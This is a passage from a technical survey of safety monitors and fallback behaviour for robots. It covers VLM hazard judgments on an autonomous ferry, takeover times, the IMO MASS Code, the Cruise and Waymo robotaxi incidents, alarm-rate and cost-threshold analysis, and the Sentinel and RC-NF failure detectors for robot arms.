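| GPT-4.1 | 5.7 s | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5, minimal | 7.1 s | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5, medium | 30.0 s | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5, high | 59.2 s | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.62 |

The two fast models kept about 96 percent of the slowest model's score while answering in under 10 seconds. They kept only 83 to 87 percent on diver flags, where even the slowest model did poorly. Models often mistook the flag for an ordinary buoy or marker. Some other fast models scored much lower. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, took 4.5 seconds but scored 0.51 overall and 0.07 on diver flags.

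GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. The judge was not told which model had written each answer, but it may still have been biased toward answers that resembled its own.

### Agreement with human judgment

For each scene, at least 11 people marked every numbered option they found acceptable and picked the best one. An option counted as acceptable if at least 60 percent of them agreed, and up to three options could count as best. Each model answered three times, and its majority choice counted as its answer. Christensen and colleagues compared the models with fixed rules that used only the geometry of the same paths. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

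| Method | Acceptable, real scenes (of 20) | Acceptable, edited scenes (of 20) | Acceptable, all | Among the best, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low effort | 11 | 16 | 68% | 48% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 8 | 16 | 60% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 13 | 45% | 38% |
| Always hold station | 5 | 13 | 45% | 38% |
| Path farthest to starboard (right) | 14 | 6 | 50% | 13% |
| Path with the most clearance | 7 | 5 | 30% | 5% |
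| Path closest to straight ahead | 3 | 2 | 13% | 0% |

GPT-5 with low effort did best overall, taking about 16 seconds per answer. But the test had only 40 scenes, and the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate of acceptable choices (52 to 80 percent) overlaps the starboard rule's (35 to 65 percent). Luck may also have raised its score somewhat, since it was the best of 21 configurations tested on the same scenes.

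GPT-5's lead over the starboard rule in acceptable choices came entirely from the edited images. On the 20 real scenes, the starboard rule made acceptable choices more often, but it chose a best option in only one scene, while GPT-5 did so in six. Real fires and signs may be harder to recognize than the edited ones.

GPT-4.1 described the scenes almost as well as the slowest model, but its choices scored exactly the same as holding station in all four categories, so it probably held station nearly every time. A good description is therefore weak evidence that a model will choose a good path.

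When a rater found no option acceptable, the study counted that as a vote for holding station. The results therefore don't show how often the list lacked a good option, and they may favor models that hold station.

### Distance from a fire

For the ten fire scenes, Christensen and colleagues marked the fire's position and calculated how the vessel's distance from it would change at 1 knot. On average, after 60 seconds, the path closest to straight ahead would bring the vessel 4.3 meters closer, and the starboard rule would bring it 2.9 meters closer. Holding station would leave the distance unchanged, and GPT-5 with low effort would increase it by 3.5 meters.

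More than half of that total gain came from one scene, in which the vessel moved 19.5 meters farther from the fire. The average gain in the other nine scenes was about 1.7 meters. After 10 seconds, GPT-5's choices had brought the vessel 0.3 meters closer to the fire on average, probably because every path starts forward. The calculation assumes the fire stays in place and ignores the model's response time.

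### The harbor runs

Five runs on the water used a diver flag on a blue buoy as the hazard. A person triggered each alert by hand, so the runs did not test detection. GPT-5, set to medium reasoning effort, chose a path in about 30 seconds. In the run that Christensen and colleagues describe in detail, it recognized the flag and chose a path down the middle of the channel, to the left of the buoy.

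All five operators took over and docked without a collision, although three had never driven a boat and none had driven one remotely. Several were unsure whether the vessel was steering itself or only making suggestions. They found the model's text too long to read during the maneuver and wanted the warnings drawn on the camera image.

The method assumes that the vessel is at rest when the alert comes. At its normal speed of 2 knots, it would travel about 31 meters while waiting 30 seconds for an answer, and it might already have passed the paths it was choosing from.

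### How long a human takeover takes

The harbor runs don't show how long a takeover takes, because the organizers brought each operator to the controls after the vessel had started its maneuver. Christensen and colleagues cite three other studies on this point. Shyshova and colleagues (2024) concluded from first experiments with highly automated inland vessels that takeovers can take more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. Survey results from Wróbel and colleagues (2025) suggest that a takeover on a merchant ship can take minutes, including the walk to the controls. Veitch and colleagues (2024) found that operators performed worse when they supervised three vessels than when they supervised one, and that having 20 or 60 seconds to respond also made a material difference.

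If the operator needs 20 seconds to take over, a model that takes 7 seconds leaves 13 seconds for the maneuver to help, while one that takes 30 seconds finishes after the operator has control. If the operator needs three minutes, the vessel could travel 93 meters at 1 knot, and one choice from one image is a poor basis for traveling that far. Christensen and colleagues recommend, but did not test, using a fast model that keeps reassessing the scene, with a slower one when time permits.

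### The IMO code in 2026

IMO adopted the draft in May 2026 as a voluntary code, the Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, or MASS Code, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). Maritime Commons' *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), a US Coast Guard notice, confirms that it took effect on July 1. The code applies to cargo ships, so it would not cover a small ferry like milliAmpère. After a planned period of practical experience, IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032.

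IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) contains the adopted text. If one function leaves its operational design domain but the ship as a whole is still within its limits, the ship is in a "degraded state" and can continue. If the ship leaves those limits, it should enter a fallback state and notify its crew and operators. Contingency plans cover situations that the fallback state can't handle.

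The code calls for fallback responses that are predefined and testable. Semantic Lookout's speed and path filter meet this requirement, but the VLM's choice is harder to test in advance, and a national maritime authority would have to decide whether it qualifies. The code also calls for an override that takes control immediately, which the gradual joystick transition might not satisfy. Under the code, operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to take over, and approval may need to be reviewed when a control center adds a second ship. The studies of takeover times and of operators with three vessels give practical reasons for both provisions.

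### Choosing how strongly to respond

An unfamiliar object on the quay and a person in the water ahead call for different responses. Engineers can prepare several for the same robot:

| Response | When it suits | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event and continue | The scene is unusual, but nothing in it affects the task | A hazard develops before the next check |
| Slow down | A verdict is pending or uncertain | The robot needs its speed to stay in control or clear a dangerous place |
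| Hold position | The hazard is ahead and the present position is safe | The hazard is moving toward the robot |
| Retreat | The hazard is approaching and there is a clear way out | The robot can't sense what is behind it |
| Stop the motors | The robot's own motion or force is the danger | The robot needs power to stay in place, as a boat in a current does |
| Call a human | The decision needs knowledge or authority that the robot lacks | The person has too little time or too many other robots |

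The order of the responses depends on the robot, since stopping the motors is mild for a wheeled robot on level ground but would make a drone fall. Calling a human should accompany another response, since the robot has to do something while it waits.

A high anomaly score justifies logging the event and perhaps slowing down. If the VLM identifies a hazard on the robot's path, that justifies holding position or retreating. If a distance sensor shows that a collision is close, the robot should act without waiting for the VLM.

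It should also escalate while stronger responses are still possible. Suppose a vessel moving at 2 knots raises an alarm 60 meters from a diver flag and must stay 20 meters away. It has 39 seconds before it gets too close, which is not enough for a 30-second verdict followed by a 20-second takeover. If the vessel slows to 1 knot at the first alarm, it has 78 seconds, which is enough for both. If the verdict is that the alarm was false, the vessel has lost only about 15 seconds.

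Calling the operator at the first alarm would save more time, but every false alarm would interrupt someone who may be watching other vessels. A reasonable compromise is for the vessel to slow down based on the anomaly score alone and call the operator as soon as a fast model identifies a possible hazard.

Resuming normal operation should require stronger evidence than slowing down did, at least where the fallback is harmless. One "safe" verdict is not enough, and three from the same model on the same image add little, because the model may repeat its mistake. The robot needs new images that clearly show where the hazard was, preferably supported by another sensor. A missing answer or a blocked camera is no reason to resume. After a diver flag, someone has to confirm that the divers are out of the water, because they may still be below a surface that looks clear.

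## When the fallback does the harm: two driverless-car incidents

A fallback can injure someone or block a street even when it runs as designed. This happened twice with driverless taxis in San Francisco. As far as is publicly known, neither incident involved a VLM monitor. But a VLM's alarm would trigger similar fallbacks, and the harm would be similar if the alarm were wrong or if many robots stopped at once.

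### Cruise, October 2023: pulling over with a person under the car

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, ran her over and stopped. It then drove forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favorably as possible. The table gives times relative to the moment the robotaxi hit the woman.

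| Time | On the street | In the robotaxi's software |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 s | The Nissan approaches the woman | Predicts paths that could cross, but does not consider a collision between the two |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her | Keeps the robotaxi's speed at about 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Does not brake |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi is doing 19.1 mph | Detects something in the lane, brakes and steers |
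| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph | Classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops on top of her | |
| 1.83 s | It moves forward again | Starts to pull over |
| 5.8 s | A wheel is slipping against her legs | Detects a fault in the car's motion and begins to stop |
| 8.8 s | The robotaxi stops for good | |

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, the software either pulled the car out of traffic after a collision or kept it where it was, depending on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. The software classified this collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, whereas it would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact.

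The fallback was wrong because the software mistook the woman's position. It had lost track of her as a pedestrian but had braked in case the object ahead was a person. It then placed her beside the car when she was under it. A map error also contributed. Cruise found that it kept the software from recognizing that the robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where the maneuver was supposed to end.

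A camera on the robotaxi's left side showed the woman's legs throughout, and remote operators had a live connection within five seconds of the impact. But the car stood still for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. No person could have responded in that time, and neither could any of the VLMs timed so far. Even AlphaAdj's single-pass score took three times as long. If the software had kept the car still for another three or four seconds, an operator could have seen the scene before the car moved.

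Koopman recommends such a wait after any collision, and says that a car should not move until it knows where every nearby person is, including anyone under it. Engineers call the goal of the pull-over a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the industry document defining the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The stop need not be the least dangerous option, and the definition doesn't cover the danger of the manoeuvre used to reach it.

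The robotaxi might have dragged the woman up to 100 feet if the wheel fault had not ended the maneuver. The wheel check didn't identify a person either, but it detected that the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which was enough to stop the fallback. A robot with a VLM monitor needs similar checks during its fallback. AESOP, for example, doesn't use its fast detector during that time.

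California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because the company had not told regulators about the dragging. Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The updated software would have kept the car still on October 2. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, too rarely for ordinary test driving to reveal.

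### Waymo, December 2025: many cars waiting for the same answer

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog of requests built up.

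The cars waited where they were, often at intersections or in traffic lanes. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), more than 1,500 were stuck for two minutes or longer. The Voice of San Francisco reports "almost 1,600 stoppages", so the 1,500 figure may count some cars more than once.

City officials questioned Waymo at a hearing on March 2, 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

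A single car that waits half a minute at a dark signal does almost no harm. The trouble comes from the queue. KQED reports that Waymo has 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Suppose all 70 are on duty and spend 30 seconds on each request, so they can answer 140 a minute. If cars send 100 requests a minute, nobody waits long. If an outage raises this to 200, the backlog grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach an operator. Those cars also block others that don't need help, and the resulting traffic jams may cause new requests. (The 30 seconds and the request rates are illustrative.)

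Testing one car at a time won't reveal this failure, because each car follows its rule correctly. The rule depends on an operator being free to answer, and the outage that triggered the cars' requests also made the operators unavailable. The requests were much the same, so one decision about the outage, sent to every car in the area, could have replaced many separate confirmations.

Waymo's first change was to send its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also told the hearing that it had improved staffing for major incidents, given its hotline workers more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity. Since July 1, 2026, a state law has required robotaxi companies to let emergency workers reach a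 human operator within 30 seconds. A later KQED article mentions a city supervisor's new inquiry into a traffic breakdown on July 4.

Knowing about outages won't help with every mass alarm. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could also cut the mobile network and damage the roads, so the cars would need a fallback that works without an operator and doesn't leave them stopped in a traffic lane.

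The two companies made opposite mistakes, one moving too soon and the other waiting too long. Cruise's cars had blocked traffic several times before the 2023 crash, and Koopman thinks it conceivable that public criticism of this led the company to make them clear the lane so quickly. How long a robot should wait for a person depends on what harm it could do by moving. A car that has just hit something should stay still until a person has checked the scene. A car at a dark traffic signal should wait only for a set time, then cross if the way is clear or park out of the way.

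### Robots that cannot simply stop

A stopped car stays where it is, but a humanoid robot needs power to stay upright. It can be roughly modeled as a rigid rod that pivots at the ankle, with its weight concentrated 0.8 meters above the floor. If it is leaning by one degree when the power goes off, it leans by 20 degrees after about one second and hits the floor after about 1.5 seconds. A real robot's knees would also give way. Llama 3.2 Vision took 1.60 seconds on average to answer on the Unitree G1 humanoid, so a second answer would come too late to undo a power cut caused by the first.

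During a fallback, such a robot has to keep its motors running until it has stepped into a stable stance, knelt, or sat down. This takes space and time, and it may be impossible on stairs or next to a small child. Safety standards distinguish between stops that cut the power immediately and stops that keep it on.

With a robot arm, the right fallback depends on what the arm is holding:

- An arm that is lifting a patient must not let go or go limp. If it freezes, the patient is left hanging, so it should lower the patient onto the bed.
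- An arm that is carrying a pan of hot oil should put it down on a heatproof surface that engineers have chosen in advance. A sudden stop could spill the oil.
- An arm that is pressing someone against a table should back away. Brakes that lock the joints would keep the person trapped.

A VLM could help tell these cases apart, but the robot would then use its answer to choose the fallback as well as to trigger it. A force sensor in the gripper can at least confirm that the arm is holding something, and a rule can forbid the gripper to open while the sensor detects an object.

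### How many alarms a 5 percent error rate produces

AESOP's threshold lets 5 percent of ordinary observations raise an alarm, and its fast detector can run ten times a second. At that rate, it would check 36,000 observations in an hour without any hazard and flag about 1,800.

Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a steam vent that looks like smoke in one frame will usually look like smoke in the next. If each mistake lasts three seconds on average, it spans 30 frames, and the 1,800 flagged frames become 60 alarms an hour. If the errors were independent from frame to frame, almost every flagged frame would be a separate alarm, about 1,710 an hour.

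That is still one alarm a minute per robot. If a person needs 30 seconds to check each alarm, two robots take up all of that person's time. A slow reasoner can dismiss many of the alarms before a person has to check them. In AESOP's tests, GPT-4 selected the fallback for 10 percent of the harmless anomalies. At that rate, each robot would still make six needless fallbacks an hour.

Engineers sometimes require several flagged frames in a row before the robot reacts. Requiring three would reduce 1,710 alarms to about four if errors were independent. It would remove hardly any if mistakes lasted three seconds, because most would span many more than three frames. Requiring a longer run would remove more alarms but leave the robot less time to react. A view from a different angle or a different kind of sensor is a better test of whether an alarm is real.

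The false alarm rate per frame is therefore a poor predictor of how often a robot will stop. Developers also need to report the number of separate alarms per hour of operation, measured on continuous recordings.

### When a fallback is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that there is a hazard, given everything the robot has observed. If there is one, the expected harm is $L_{\text{continue}}$ if the robot carries on and $L_{\text{fallback}}$ if it starts the fallback. If there is none, carrying on costs nothing and the fallback costs $C$. The fallback is the better choice when

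$$p\,L_{\text{continue}} > p\,L_{\text{fallback}} + (1-p)\,C$$

With $B = L_{\text{continue}} - L_{\text{fallback}}$ for the harm that the fallback avoids, this becomes

$$p\,B > (1-p)\,C, \qquad \text{or, if } B > 0, \qquad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

Both incidents fit this rule. For Cruise, $B$ was negative because pulling over did more harm than staying still would have. When $B$ is negative, the fallback is not justified at any probability of a hazard. For Waymo, $C$ was small for one car but grew as more cars stopped, so a threshold that was right for a single car was too low for the fleet.

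Suppose a warehouse robot meets a hazard, such as a person kneeling behind a pallet, on one trip in 10,000. Its monitor detects 90 percent of these hazards and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the other trips. Hitting someone costs $50,000 on average, counting injury and lost work, and stopping after the alarm reduces this to $10,000, so $B$ is $40,000. A needless stop costs $5 in a side aisle but $100 in the main aisle, where other robots queue behind it. Slowing down in the main aisle costs $2 but avoids only $20,000 of the harm.

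Over 10,000 trips, the monitor raises 500 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 correct ones, so about one alarm in 560 corresponds to a real hazard.

| Response to an alarm | Lowest probability that justifies it | Net benefit per 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in a side aisle | 1 in 8,000 | $33,500 |
| Stop in the main aisle | 1 in 400 | −$14,000 |
| Slow down in the main aisle | 1 in 10,000 | $17,000 |

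The robot should stop for an alarm in the side aisle, even though more than 99 percent of its alarms there are false, but should only slow down for the same alarm in the main aisle. These results depend heavily on how common the hazard is, and if it occurs on one trip in a million, none of the three responses is justified. The hazard's frequency is hard to know in advance. Even after three weeks of analysis, Cruise's estimate of how common its own fault was spanned a factor of ten.

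The rule also requires a calibrated probability, not a VLM's unchecked confidence score. The harm from a needless stop can include injuries too. According to *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), a recall record, Cruise had to correct software that could brake suddenly and increase the risk of a crash when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind.

### When people stop responding

The warehouse calculation assumes that the 500th false alarm gets the same response as the first, which is reasonable for a robot that stops automatically but not for a person. Bedside monitors in hospitals sound so often without need that staff answer late, turn down the volume or switch alarms off, a problem they call alarm fatigue.

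Companies also loosen safeguards that interrupt them too often. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small and relaxed them after the outage. The change may well have been right, since the cars had crossed thousands of dark signals, but the pressure to make it came from blocked streets. People drop burdensome procedures in emergencies as well. On the night of the Cruise crash, employees abandoned the company's incident plan because it was "too manually intensive", according to one of the reports, which Koopman quotes.

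The cost $C$ of calling a person should therefore include the attention the call takes from other robots and the chance that the person will ignore the next call. This makes the threshold for calling higher than the threshold for stopping. In the side aisle, the robot can stop at every alarm, take new images from another angle, and call a person only if the new images still appear to show the hazard.

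## Sentinel and RC-NF: catching a robot arm's failures during a task

A robot arm can fail when nothing unusual is in view. In the block-and-bowl experiment by Elhafsi and colleagues, alarms about strange objects on the table barely predicted whether the arm would fail. Two later systems monitor what the arm does instead. Sentinel (2024) checks the arm's planned movements and has a VLM judge a video of the task. RC-NF (March 2026) compares the motion of the arm and the objects with their motion in successful runs, and its detector contains no VLM.

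### Sentinel's first detector: do successive plans agree?

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sentinel, which monitors controllers that learn from human demonstrations and draw each plan at random from a range of plausible ones. In the tests, the controller generated a plan of 16 movements, the arm carried out the first 4 or 8, and the controller then generated a new plan of 16. Consecutive plans therefore overlapped by 12 or 8 movements.

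A sound policy may propose passing an obstacle on the left in one plan and on the right in the next, so a comparison of two single plans would cause false alarms. Sentinel's fast detector, called STAC, draws a batch of 32 to 256 plans at each decision and compares the batches. One of its measures is

$$\hat D = \mathbb{E}[s(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[s(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[s(a,b)], \qquad s(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\beta}$$

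Here $a$ and $a'$ are plans from the old batch and $b$ and $b'$ are plans from the new one, all cut to the overlapping movements. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the similarity $s$ falls from 1 toward 0 as two plans diverge. If both batches contain the same mix of left and right, the terms cancel and $\hat D$ is close to zero. If the old plans went left and the new ones go right, $\hat D$ is large.

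STAC adds up these distances over the run:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=1}^{j} \hat D_i$$

where $\hat D_i$ compares the batches from decisions $i-1$ and $i$, and $j$ is the latest decision. It raises an alarm when $\eta_t$ exceeds a threshold $\gamma$, the 95th percentile of the final scores from successful runs. The score never falls, so a run that crosses $\gamma$ at any point also ends above it. This is why the threshold limits false alarms to about 5 percent of successful runs, provided that they resemble the recorded ones. The drawback is delay, since an early inconsistency has to push the score past a total that is normal only at the end of a run.

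The 5 percent limit requires at least 19 recorded runs. Agia and colleagues used 50 for each simulated task but only 10 for the real robot, and the lowest limit 10 runs can support is about 9 percent.

### Sentinel's second detector: is the task progressing?

STAC can't detect a policy that sticks to a bad plan, for example one that stalls or confidently lays a blanket beside the box it should cover. Sentinel uses a VLM to detect these failures. The model receives a video of the run so far, at about one image per second, with a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The times help the model tell a slow robot from a stuck one. Sentinel prompts the model to write its own questions about the video, answer them, assess the progress and finish with "ok" or "failure".

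When GPT-4o received only the latest image of a robot closing a box, it classified every successful run as a failure. It couldn't detect the lids once they were folded down, so it labeled them as still open. With the whole video, its false alarm rate fell to 9 percent.

Sentinel stops the arm if either detector raises an alarm, so the combined false alarm rate can be as high as the sum of the two detectors' rates. The statistical limit on false alarms covers only STAC, because the VLM has no comparable calibration.

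### Detection rates and delays in 2024

Agia and colleagues ran the tests on two simulated tasks, closing a box and covering a box with a blanket, and one real task, pushing a chair under a table. They caused failures by changing the size or position of the objects. Each cell gives the share of failed runs detected, then the share of successful runs with a false alarm.

| Test | STAC | VLM | Sentinel (both) |
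|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, mostly erratic failures | 99% / 6% | 77% / 9% | 100% / 13% |
| Closing a box, mostly failures to progress | 65% / 3% | 88% / 11% | 96% / 14% |
| Covering a box | 12% / 7% | 85% / 7% | 88% / 11% |
| Pushing a real chair | 80% / 10% | 90% / 0% | 100% / 10% |

The chair test had only ten failed and ten successful runs, so one run changes a rate by 10 percentage points.

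The VLM was GPT-4o in every row except the third, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a majority vote over several prompts. GPT-4o raised false alarms on 95 percent of the successful covering runs, and Claude did so on about two thirds of the successful box-closing runs, so the table shows the better model for each task. An engineer with a new task would not know in advance which model would work better, and both models are now out of date.

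On the chair failures, STAC raised its alarm an average of 9.8 seconds into the run, and GPT-4o an average of 12.9 seconds. Both times are positions in a recording, so they appear to exclude GPT-4o's response time, which averaged 14.0 seconds. On a moving robot, GPT-4o's alarm would then come about 27 seconds into the run. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because failures to progress rarely need urgent action. That is true of a misplaced blanket, but an arm steadily pouring boiling water into the wrong container would need to be stopped quickly, and STAC might miss it because the arm's plan is consistent.

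Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret later tested STAC on a soldering robot in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, with less favorable results. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal moment scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. STAC scored 0.54, while their own detector, which compares camera images with ordinary runs, scored 0.87. They suspect that some failures were visible in the image but did not affect the arm's motion. They also scored single frames rather than whole runs, and STAC was not designed to score single frames.

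Comparing images has the opposite weakness. In the box-closing test, a detector based on CLIP embeddings raised a false alarm on every successful run with a box of unfamiliar size, because it treated the change in appearance as a failure.

### How RC-NF scores a movement

*RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a compact model only on successful runs, 50 for each of ten simulated tasks. Before a run, a person or program has to mark the relevant objects in the first camera image. SAM2, a program that tracks objects through video, then follows their outlines, and RC-NF places a grid of points on each object. The model's input is the path of these points over the last 12 time steps.

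RC-NF stands for robot-conditioned normalizing flow. A normalizing flow is a reversible function that a network learns from examples. Here it transforms the complicated paths of the points so that normal paths form a simple bell-shaped distribution around a known center and unusual paths land far from it.

RC-NF does this in 12 stages. Each stage splits the 12 time steps into two halves. It leaves one half unchanged, and stretches and shifts the other by amounts that a network calculates from the unchanged half, the robot's state and the task. The unchanged half is still available afterward, so the stage can be reversed exactly. This makes it possible to calculate a probability density for any path $x$:

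$$\log p(x \mid c) = \text{const} - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - \mu_{\text{task}}\rVert^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{12} \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f_{i,c}}{\partial y_{i-1}}\right|$$

The condition $c$ is the task and the robot's state (its joint positions, gripper and hand pose). The path ends at $z$ after all the stages, $\mu_{\text{task}}$ is the center for that task, and $y_{i-1}$ is the input to stage $f_{i,c}$. The last term corrects for the stretching, because a stage that doubles all distances in one direction halves the density of the data there. The anomaly score is $-\log p(x \mid c)$, and the alarm threshold again comes from successful runs.

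Conditioning on the robot's state lets RC-NF evaluate the object's motion relative to the arm's. A stationary cup is normal while the arm approaches it, but abnormal once the arm has lifted its hand to carry the cup away. When Zhou and colleagues removed the robot's state from the input, AUC for failed grasps fell from 0.93 to 0.63.

Processing one image takes 86.7 milliseconds on an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card, which confirms the claim of under 100 milliseconds. SAM2 takes 50 milliseconds of this and the flow takes 30. The time from a failure to an alarm is longer, because the abnormal motion first has to become large enough to raise the score. A robot's own computer may also be slower.

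### The comparison with prompted VLMs

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark, LIBERO-Anomaly-10, in which they deliberately caused three kinds of failure in simulation. The gripper stayed open when it should have closed, the object slipped because they set the gripper's friction to zero, or the arm carried a book to the wrong compartment of a desk organizer. They asked the VLMs for an anomaly score from 0 to 10, using a version of Sentinel's prompt. FAIL-Detect is an earlier detector that also learns from successful runs.

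| AUC | Gripper stays open | Object slips | Wrong compartment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| FAIL-Detect | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| RC-NF | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

GPT-5 came close to RC-NF on the two grasping failures. The third column covers only one task, which involves a book and three wrong compartments, while the other two cover all ten. The published averages weight the columns accordingly, but that task still accounts for about three quarters of RC-NF's lead over GPT-5. Without it, the averages would be 0.93 for RC-NF and 0.90 for GPT-5.

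The VLMs were at a disadvantage because they received images of only 256 by 256 pixels. The benchmark's labels also worked against them, since they mark every moment as abnormal from the point where the arm turns toward the wrong compartment, when its destination may not yet be clear. But the comparison was lenient about speed. To reduce the effect of slow answers, Zhou and colleagues ran many VLM queries in parallel and took one result per second, whereas a robot would have had to wait for each answer.

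AUC also doesn't depend on any particular threshold, so it doesn't show how often RC-NF would stop an arm needlessly during an hour of work.

### Rollback and replanning

In laboratory demonstrations, RC-NF monitored a real arm that the VLA policy π0 controlled. The task was to put a blue ball into an open drawer, and the alarm led to one of two responses:

- **Rollback.** A person took the ball out of the gripper and put it back on the table. RC-NF's alarm started a homing procedure, which moved the arm back toward its starting position until the anomaly score fell below the threshold. Then π0 took over again and picked up the ball. Without RC-NF, π0 carried on toward the drawer with an empty gripper.
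- **Replanning.** The drawer closed partway through the task. RC-NF paused the arm and alerted a person or a language-model planner, who had to produce a new sequence: put the ball down, open the drawer, then continue.

RC-NF's score doesn't distinguish between these cases. The system tries the rollback first and requests a new plan if that doesn't help. Zhou and colleagues give no success rate for either response.

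Moving the arm back is a suitable response to a ball on a table, but it can do harm if the gripper has caught someone's sleeve. A low anomaly score means the motion looks familiar again, but the cause of the alarm may still be present.

### When the motion is right and the meaning is wrong

RC-NF's result on the book task suggests that a monitor doesn't need to understand the instruction to catch an arm that smoothly does the wrong thing. RC-NF had learned where the book goes in this task. In a further test, Zhou and colleagues added the three other compartments to the training data as separate tasks, so that the data included every movement. RC-NF's accuracy hardly changed when it received the task as an input, but fell to about 0.6 when it didn't.

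But the task input is one of ten fixed vectors, each assigned to one instruction. A robot that receives a new instruction has no vector for it and no successful runs to compare with, while a VLM can at least read the instruction.

RC-NF's points also record only the position and shape of the tracked objects, not what they are. One of RC-NF's ten training tasks is to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. The table shows what each detector could be expected to catch in that task, judging by its inputs. The benchmark tested only one of these four cases, the slip.

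| What happens | STAC | RC-NF | VLM with video |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mug slips from the gripper | Only if the plans become erratic | Yes | Usually, but seconds later |
| The arm sets the mug down beside the microwave | No | Yes | Probably, near the end of the task |
| The arm heats a different mug | No | Only if it is tracking the right mug | If it can tell the mugs apart |
| The right mug has a metal spoon in it | No | No | If the spoon is visible and the prompt asks about danger |

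LIBERO-Anomaly-10 has no cases like the last two. The VLMs were prompted to assume the objects' identities were correct and to concentrate on how well the robot moved. The benchmark therefore supports replacing a VLM for detecting slips, missed grasps and wrong destinations in tasks with recorded examples. It doesn't test whether a robot needs a VLM to detect dangers that don't change its motion. RC-NF's real-world system also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark the objects in the first image. If Gemini marks the wrong mug and the arm picks up that mug, the motion looks normal.

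Smooth failures do occur in practice. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for VLA policies, describes "stable but task-irrelevant interactions" in which the policy misreads the instruction. Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) built a test for this kind of failure in *I-FailSense*. They paired half of their recordings of successful simulated tasks with the wrong instruction, such as "lift the blue block" for a robot lifting a red one. Every motion in the test is competent, so a detector that ignores the instruction can do no better than chance. They trained a VLM with 3 billion parameters to detect these failures, and it reached 90 percent accuracy in simulation and 74 percent on real recordings. It judges completed runs, so it can report that the arm lifted the wrong block but can't prevent it.

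A lightweight detector and a VLM can also run in sequence, like AESOP's fast detector and slow reasoner. Rolland and colleagues use a small VLM to check each alarm from their image detector. The VLM receives the current image, a matching image from a successful run and a map of the suspicious regions. It then classifies the change as harmless, like stray screws on the workbench, or as a failure, like a dropped soldering iron. On the soldering task, the combination flagged 86 percent of the failure frames and 25 percent of the other frames. The VLM removed many false alarms but also dismissed a few real failures.

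In this order, the VLM never examines the mug with the spoon if the first detector raises no alarm. A separate VLM check before the arm starts would handle that case better, because a slow answer does no harm while the arm isn't moving.

### Showing the VLM past failures

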